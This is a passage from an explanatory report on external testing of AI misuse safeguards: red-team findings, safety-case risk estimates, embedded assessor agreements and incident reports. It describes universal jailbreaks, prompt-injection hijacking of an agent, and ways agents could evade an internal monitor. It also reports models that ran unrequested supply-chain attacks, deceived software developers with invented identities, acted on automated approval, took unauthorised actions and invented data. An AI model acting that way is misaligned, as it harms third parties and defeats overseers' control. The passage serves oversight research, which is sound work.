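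Flaw reporting has advanced further, and the tool that Longpre and colleagues built makes it easier to alert several companies at once. But few reporting channels accept anonymous reports, so a researcher who fears a ban usually has to reveal their identity to the company that could ban them. Even with a common disclosure process, someone who found a serious weakness by breaking the terms of service would have reason to keep quiet unless a safe harbour protected them.

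## Tests with special access by government institutes and contractors

Developers invite some outsiders to attack their safeguards, which lets these testers do so without risking a ban. Many also get access that the public lacks, such as to a model with its classifiers turned off. The most prominent testers are two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which work with developers under voluntary agreements. Nonprofits and security companies do similar work, and developers name some of them in system cards.

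### What the testers get

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked developers for a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, alongside the version planned for release. It also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the engineers who knew it best.

A year later, two developers described granting much of this. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received helpful-only models, prototype safeguards, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off selected safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access,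 which also included the classifiers' scores and a record of known weaknesses.

Each kind of access helps with some of the five claims a developer may make about a safeguard.

| What testers get | What they can find out | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no safeguards | What someone could do after getting past all of them | Risk is low enough |
| Safeguards they can switch off separately | How much each layer stops | The safeguard exists and withstands attack |
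| Prototype safeguards | Weaknesses the developer can fix before release | The safeguard withstands attack |
| Classifier scores | How close a blocked request came to getting through | The safeguard withstands attack |
| Internal policies and design documents | What the developer meant to block, and where the rules have gaps | The safeguard exists and covers the stated harms |
| Direct contact with engineers | Whether a surprising result is a real flaw, and whether a fix worked | The safeguard exists and withstands attack |

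None of these shows that a safeguard is still running months later. Testers have to return to the live product to check this, as AISI and CAISI did with Anthropic's classifiers.

Switching off one layer of safeguards lets testers see how much each layer contributes, which black-box testers usually can't do. With the classifiers off, a tester can measure how often the model refuses by itself.

Scores also reveal differences that a customer can't see. Suppose a system blocks everything that scores above 0.6, and two harmful requests score 0.98 and 0.61. A customer would see two identical refusals, but a tester with access to the scores would know that the safeguard almost missed the second request.

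This access makes the testers stronger than most attackers. If a team with internal documents and no risk of a ban finds a jailbreak, a real attacker might need much longer to find it. But if the same team finds nothing, that is much better evidence of a strong safeguard than a failed attempt by the public.

### What the institutes found in 2025

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. In each cycle, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks and OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to AISI's findings.

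AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others exposed faults in the product or in how the company enforced its policies. AISI also found ways for harmful material to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A test of the classifier alone would have missed these because the material never reached the classifier.

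AISI could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of this work, but OpenAI reports that by then they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. AISI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a real attacker, who would eventually lose their account. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. The tests therefore measured how many flags an attack produced, but not how quickly OpenAI would act on them or how easily the attacker could return.

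CAISI also tested ChatGPT agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. It found two software flaws that seemed harmless because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and could then take over the computer systems the agent was using in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. These safeguards protect customers from attackers rather than stop customers from misusing the model, but the case shows why testers should attack the whole product as well as its parts.

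Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The government teams found multiple universal jailbreaks, and one exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that attack. The teams also built software that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it worked universally. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers during critical phases. It considers public bounties and expert teams complementary, because bounties bring in many varied reports and experts can find subtle flaws that take longer to understand.

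These accounts are good evidence that the tests led to better safeguards, but they are less useful for judging how good the safeguards became. Neither company says how many hours the institutes spent on each version or how often their attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns, but its post doesn't include the results.

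### Five steps for evaluating a safeguard

AISI has also published advice on how developers should organise their own evaluations. The AI Security Institute sets out a process of five steps, which a developer worried about ransomware might follow like this:

1. State the requirement. The developer commits to preventing users from getting help with ransomware, and specifies which attackers it has in mind, such as criminals without programming skills. It also states its assumptions.
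2. Plan the safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers stop someone who is already using the system from getting harmful help. Identity checks and bans keep attackers out. The developer also needs a way to maintain these defences, for example by collecting new jailbreaks and retraining the classifier. The process doesn't cover theft of the model.
3. Gather evidence. The developer attacks the safeguards separately and together, runs fixed sets of requests, and uses automated attacks. Outsiders should either carry out some of the tests or assess the developer's results.
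4. Plan regular reassessment. New jailbreaks will appear after release, so the developer decides in advance how it will keep testing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so. AISI recommends sending this argument to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

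The final step matters most for transparency. OpenAI's public summary of its internal Safeguards Report on Astra resembles the published version AISI has in mind. But an outsider needs the full argument to judge whether the summary omits inconvenient evidence.

The process helps outsiders see where an argument is incomplete. For example, a developer may have excellent red-team results but no plan for reassessment. However, the five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. AISI and its collaborators tried to answer that question with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

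### Turning hours of red-teaming into risk

The safety case is the one by Clymer and colleagues discussed earlier. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests them separately and combines the results. The developer then enters the combined delay into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the safeguards reduce real misuse.

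In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tester needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak with account bans turned off, and in that time sets off enough flags for ten bans. Another test finds that opening a new account after a ban takes five hours. Together, the safeguards delay an attacker by 100 + 10 × 5 = 150 hours.

Experts then estimate that 100 novices a year will try to use the assistant for a large-scale attack, and they estimate how long these novices will persist. They also estimate that each hour of unhindered help raises a novice's chance of success by 4 in a million, compared with working without the assistant.

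| Novices | Hours before each gives up | Total hours of help, no safeguards | Total hours of help, 150-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| All 100 | | 19,000 | 10,000 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 19,000 × 0.000004 = 0.076 expected attacks a year, or about one every 13 years. With safeguards, it adds 0.040, or one every 25 years. If the developer had set a limit of 0.05 expected attacks a year beforehand, the release with safeguards would pass.

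The ten most persistent novices account for 85% of the remaining hours of help. The safeguards in this example do little against people prepared to spend months on an attack, though they work well against those who would soon have given up. A small change in the assumptions can therefore reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Expected extra attacks a year | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
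| None | 0.040 | Yes |
| Attackers get past the safeguards in 75 hours | 0.052 | No |
| 20 novices persist for 1,000 hours, and only 50 stop at 50 hours | 0.074 | No |
| The number of novices doubles | 0.080 | No |
| Everyone can use a published jailbreak all year | 0.076 | No |

Red-teaming can help estimate only the delay. Estimates of the number of novices, their persistence and the value of an hour's help come from expert judgement and other studies. Using testers more skilled than the novices, as Clymer and colleagues require, should make the estimated delay too short rather than too long. But that precaution doesn't help if skilled people share their jailbreaks with novices.

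For this reason, AISI wants developers to keep measuring risk after release, for example through a continuous jailbreak bounty, and to respond when the risk rises. In the invented example, the expected number of extra attacks would rise to 0.058 if a published jailbreak worked for half the year, but would rise by less than 0.001 if the developer fixed it within a week. The second estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a novice who obtained dangerous instructions during that week could keep them.

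AISI presents the method as one possible approach. A developer might instead show that its model is too weak to help, or society might make the targets harder to attack. The method's main benefit for outsiders is showing which numbers the developer's conclusion depends on. A reader who thinks 20 novices will persist can use that number instead and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### A fortyfold improvement

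AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report shows that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers still got past the safeguards of every system AISI tested, and protection varied between companies.

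The department didn't say how many systems AISI had tested, which companies did worst, or how much access the testers had, all of which affect how to interpret the result. If AISI had classifier scores for the newer model but not the older one, the true improvement would be greater than 40-fold. If the newer model came from a more careful company, the comparison would be weak evidence of progress across the industry.

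A 40-fold increase from a very low number can also still be a short time. For example, ten minutes becomes just under seven hours. In the invented example above, a seven-hour delay would lower the expected number of extra attacks only from 0.076 to 0.073. Novices would almost certainly take longer than AISI's experts, but without an estimate of how much longer, the finding isn't enough to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

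Later work has made expert hours a less reliable measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When an attack is largely automated, testers also need to report how much computing power it used and how many flags it set off. AISI has since studied other safeguards, reporting in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection.

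### Astra with its classifiers off

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on). The public could not measure this. AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Other language models stood in for the outside world, so Astra couldn't harm anyone.

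Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results AISI published on 28 September. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers. It occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

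In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Neither account explains why 12% later became 29.2%. AISI may have changed the test, the version of the model or the way it counted attacks, so the figures may not be comparable.

A customer who tried the same experiment on the released product would have faced its classifiers. If no attack succeeded, the customer couldn't tell whether Astra had behaved well or a classifier had stopped it. AISI could also read the model's reasoning, and found that Astra often asked for permission to act and sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply, even when it had recognised the reply as automated.

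Astra may have attacked more readily in this test because it suspected that the environment was simulated. AISI was still investigating that possibility when OpenAI published the card. The test measured what the model did on its own initiative, so 29.2% does not measure how often a criminal who asked for help would succeed. The result still shows that a failure of Astra's classifiers could be serious even when the user means no harm.

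AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The published results include only the rate with the classifiers off, 29.2%. To measure how well the safeguards work, a tester would need to repeat the experiment with the classifiers on. If the rate then fell to 1%, for example, the classifiers would have prevented about 97% of the attacks.

For a harder test in December 2026, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released that year would break in, but that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6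 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. OpenAI replied, as quoted in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the release's safety depends on safeguards the test didn't measure.

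### Testers named in system cards

Developers also cite tests by private organisations, but these often cover something other than misuse safeguards, so a long list of names can overstate how many outsiders have checked those safeguards. The Astra card includes work by Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage by the model itself. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tested whether instructions hidden in websites or documents could make Astra act against its user. It estimated that 8.5% of these attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on, but those safeguards mainly protect the user from other people.

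The security company Irregular measured Astra's hacking ability and published the results itself in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's success rate on the easier tasks in one set was 63%, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim that Astra needs strong safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards are strong.

SecureBio's test and the red-teaming by four private organisations are much more directly relevant to misuse. In SecureBio's test, about one in six harmful biology requests got through. The four organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI hasn't named them, so readers can't look up their experience or compare OpenAI's summary with their own accounts.

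### Access on the developer's terms

Developers grant privileged access voluntarily and can withdraw it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected US organisations could use that model, but AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was restricted in the same way. AISI could still use Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but only with the safeguards that applied to any other customer. It also lost the chance to report weaknesses before launch.

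Developers have legitimate reasons for caution, because a model without safeguards can cause harm during a test. In July 2026, AISI gave models internet access with their cyber safeguards disabled, and later found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a person rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards, and in October AISI described changes to its own security. Ticong doesn't establish whether the incident influenced the decision on Mythos 5.1.

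Testers who get access often have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, but SecureBio, which had already reduced the scope of its work, got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In its 2024 plans, AISI allowed a few days for light automated tests and several weeks for a rigorous assessment of safeguards. Apollo had three days with Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

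Short tests tend to favour the developer. SecureBio's four-day test is still useful because it found that harmful requests got through, but if it had found none, that would have been weak evidence of safety.

AISI keeps its full methods confidential and asks developers not to log its tests. This secrecy protects the tests but prevents other researchers from repeating them. AISI writes its methods and a draft report before it receives a model, and has reviewers check them. If it published these plans once the tests were no longer in use, readers could see whether it had changed its measures after seeing the results.

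Private evaluators may also depend on the companies they assess. METR said in one of its reports that free use of models and access to unreleased ones gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, although it takes no other payment from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but without legal powers they also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

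The public learned the findings of AISI and CAISI's 2025 work from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, then refers readers to the posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST (2025), from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. Those posts mostly describe weaknesses the companies had fixed or were fixing, and a company has less reason to publicise a weakness it has decided to tolerate. AISI has since published unfavourable results about Astra under its own name, but they concern the model with its safeguards off. The institute's list of red-team research up to late November 2026 includes no matching study of how well Astra's misuse safeguards withstand attack.

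## Outside assessors working inside the companies

An embedded assessor works for a time in the developer's offices and on its systems, and can in principle find evidence that nobody thought to share, such as a log showing that a classifier was off for a day. A tester with privileged access usually sees only the models and documents that the developer chooses to share.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). His promise followed the news that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

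Employee-like access can mean many things. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes assessors who follow a model through training, see how the company decides to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. An ordinary employee can usually also read internal messages and ask colleagues questions without getting permission. Both kinds of access later became points of dispute at OpenAI.

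### What Anthropic has done since

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The work includes testing safeguards and assessing alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report their findings.

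Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

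Anthropic wants embedded assessors to examine information that it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and to tell the public what they conclude. It says they should be expert and independent, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the need for repeatable tests. This is hard to achieve in embedded work, because another team would need similar access to repeat a result.

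In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close companies are to using AI to build stronger models autonomously. It does not cover how well Anthropic prevents misuse of its models. Of the work Anthropic has announced, Accenture's safeguard tests and SecureBio's evaluations are more relevant to misuse.

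### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents working inside the company for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two researchers could see OpenAI's internal code and documentation, as well as the monitor's prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They mainly aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and to find out whether an agent could disable or subvert it. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the company's devices "never left the premises",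 according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA.

The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important.

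OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the organisations had not verified the fixes. The exercise is good evidence that the weaknesses existed, because the people who found them had seen the code, but readers have only OpenAI's word that they were fixed. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

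These limits mattered less for the pilot's purpose. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, reports that the two organisations wanted to show what deep access could look like and never intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system. In some earlier evaluations they had been free to disclose redactions, and they told Reuters they expected greater transparency in future ones.

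For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined participating companies' most capable internal models and wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the release of non-public information, METR wrote a public report. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whether or not a company had just released a model. This schedule works well for assessing internal monitoring, which a developer can change at any time.

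### The four November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety. Each organisation has a different task:

- Apollo Research will look for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It will assess whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
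- Goodfire, an AI research company, will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well they capture behaviour such as deception.

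The table combines terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the OpenAI and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It also draws on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and on the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. A dash means that these sources don't specify the term for that organisation.

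| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six staff | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Agreed models and periods, including code, training data, unfinished versions and monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unfinished versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
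| Staff approval | – | – | – | OpenAI must approve each embedded person |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | – | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | – | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
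| Publication | Two reports | Findings as the work progresses | – | One report, covering released models only |
| Dispute route | – | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

OpenAI also has general protocols for these assessments, covering matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But individual agreements differ enough that a reader needs to know each assessor's terms.

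Transluce describes its conditions in the most detail. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is a valuable right because refusals then become part of the evidence.

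Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released, although it will have access to at least one. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete findings, including any about unreleased models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

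Apollo also has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues proposed for embedded assessments generally. Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

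Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much more like contract work for OpenAI than an independent assessment. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should treat it differently from a review written for them.

### A standard for working conditions

Transluce plans to document its working conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. These conditions include how much time and access assessors get and who controls what they publish. If assessors report them in a standard way, readers comparing two assessments can see whether one team found less because it had less opportunity to look.

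Time is the easiest condition to compare. AEF-1 recommends at least 20 working days. The METR and Redwood pilot lasted 16, counting its first and last days. Transluce's six-week pilot spans 30 weekdays, but fewer working days because it runs over the year-end holidays. Apollo's four months are several times the minimum. All three are much longer than SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra.

Adequate time can't make up for poor access, since an assessor could spend four months reading records from the wrong part of a training run. OpenAI could also give an assessor everything AEF-1 specifies and still have weak safeguards, because the standard covers only how an evaluation is conducted.

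### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Critics say the November agreements fall far short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce says the same of its own agreement, and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

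Under Apollo's rules, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. This may deter employees from pointing out embarrassing weaknesses. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they have missed.

METR's work is also narrower in scope than it wanted. In October, METR proposed that assessors ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal, Mother Jones reported.

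OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims.

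The absence of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot. AI companies also worry that embedded staff could take secrets to competitors, and a messaging system contains a lot of private information unrelated to safety. But OpenAI's summer pilot suggests that it can manage some of this risk by having staff accompany assessors and keeping devices on the premises. AEF-1 is at least a starting point for agreeing on conditions. Neither of OpenAI's points explains why Altman promised employee-like access before the company was ready to provide it.

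Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise, and he hopes the pilot will lead to broader access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

In early December, a public dispute between Apollo and OpenAI showed how much the scope of an assessment depends on who interprets the agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). That part was OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

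Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much access the company will allow.

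With records from only one training stage, Apollo could tell whether that stage rewarded subversion, but it would learlittle about whether earlier stages did, and it couldn't establish that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) describes the same risk. An inconclusive report would not be evidence that the models are safe or unsafe.

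### What the same terms would mean for misuse classifiers

All four November assessments mainly concern alignment and internal monitoring. OpenAI says its first assessments cover "safeguards", by which it means protections for models during training and internal use. A model that never deceives OpenAI could still help a customer write ransomware, and a monitor for OpenAI's own agents may have no connection to the classifier that screens customers' requests.

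OpenAI has said it wants outside checks on misuse too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document OpenAI published in September. One of the document's four priorities is to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop models from adding to people's abilities in cyberattacks and biology. Assessors would have "grey box" access, which usually means partial knowledge of how a system works. OpenAI also wants each safety claim to name the risks, conditions, assumptions and limits involved.

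A claim about a misuse classifier might then read: "In October, the biology classifier screened every customer conversation and caught at least 95% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set." Embedded assessors would be especially useful for checking the first half of this claim. AISI has already tested classifiers with access to their scores, but only someone who can see the company's records can confirm that a classifier screened every conversation.

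Assessors could check how much traffic the classifier covers by comparing its log with a separate count of conversations, such as billing records. If the billing records show 10 million conversations and the log shows 9.2 million, the classifier missed 8% of the traffic. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests it screens would then catch about 87% of all harmful requests (95% × 92%), if those requests were spread evenly. It would catch fewer if attackers had discovered which product lacked the classifier. METR and Redwood investigated a similar question when they estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored.

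Access to code would also help assessors. In Anthropic's 2025 test, a software error let users receive more text after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. An assessor reading the code might find such an error without first finding a jailbreak that triggers it.

Some of the terms would be a bigger problem for a study of misuse than for a study of alignment. Transluce will receive a large number of transcripts, but if a company chose the transcripts for a misuse study, the assessor couldn't use them to estimate how often the company's classifier fails. Even a random sample might include none of the failures. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, the classifier missed 5 harmful ones and left about 9.99 million unflagged. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of those 5. The assessor would need to search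 the full logs, for example by running a different classifier on them and reading the conversations it scored highest. That raises a privacy problem because the conversations belong to customers.

The bar on publishing results about internal-only models could also prevent an assessor from publishing a comparison of a model with and without its safeguards. The public never receives the versions with classifiers turned off or without refusal training, so OpenAI might count them as internal-only models. If it did, the assessor could publish only the results with safeguards in place. An agreement about misuse should explicitly exempt altered versions of a released model from the bar.

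Apollo's rule about conversations would matter most when a safeguard had changed. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the company raised a classifier's threshold in October because customers complained, so the classifier now blocks fewer requests. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence, such as the change history, established it. Access to that history would let the assessor verify the change without OpenAI's confirmation.

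Redaction is easier to justify for misuse than for many other topics because findings can include unfixed jailbreaks. But the right to request removal of any "non-public information", as in Transluce's agreement, is much broader than is needed to withhold those jailbreaks. It would cover even a classifier's overall recall, if that was unpublished. Apollo's terms are better in that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI could still treat the recall figure as confidential, and Apollo could then publish its conclusion but not the figure supporting it.

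OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but the assessors also need to test the fixes. The summer pilot ended without the researchers verifying the fixes, and a single six-week visit could easily end the same way if assessors found a serious weakness in the final week. An agreement to assess misuse classifiers would need to include at least one return visit, with access to the version then in use and to the record of changes since the first visit.

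## What incidents, investigations and employees bring to light

A real incident can expose a weakness that tests and embedded assessments missed because nobody thought to look for it. The victim may also have records that the developer doesn't control. But the developer usually holds most of the evidence and chooses how much of it to publish.

### Misuse that developers report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified affected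 organisations.

The report shows that the attackers got past Claude's refusal training by disguising the purpose of their requests, and that Anthropic's account monitoring did not stop them before some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, which made the attackers' work harder.

Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own networks). It also published no logs that would let an outsider test the estimate of 80 to 90%. The news site BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had not answered its request for technical details. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the model made thousands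 of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic's report lacks the technical traces that security companies routinely publish after an attack. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' identities, and the authorities may have received more evidence than the public did, but neither explains this omission. The report is good evidence that serious misuse occurred, since Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how autonomous the attack was, because a high estimate of autonomy also advertises the model's abilities.

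### What a count of bans leaves out

Developers can report only the misuse they detect. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model over six months and the developer catches 20% of them, so it bans 200. In the next six months, it bans 400. The increase has at least three possible explanations.
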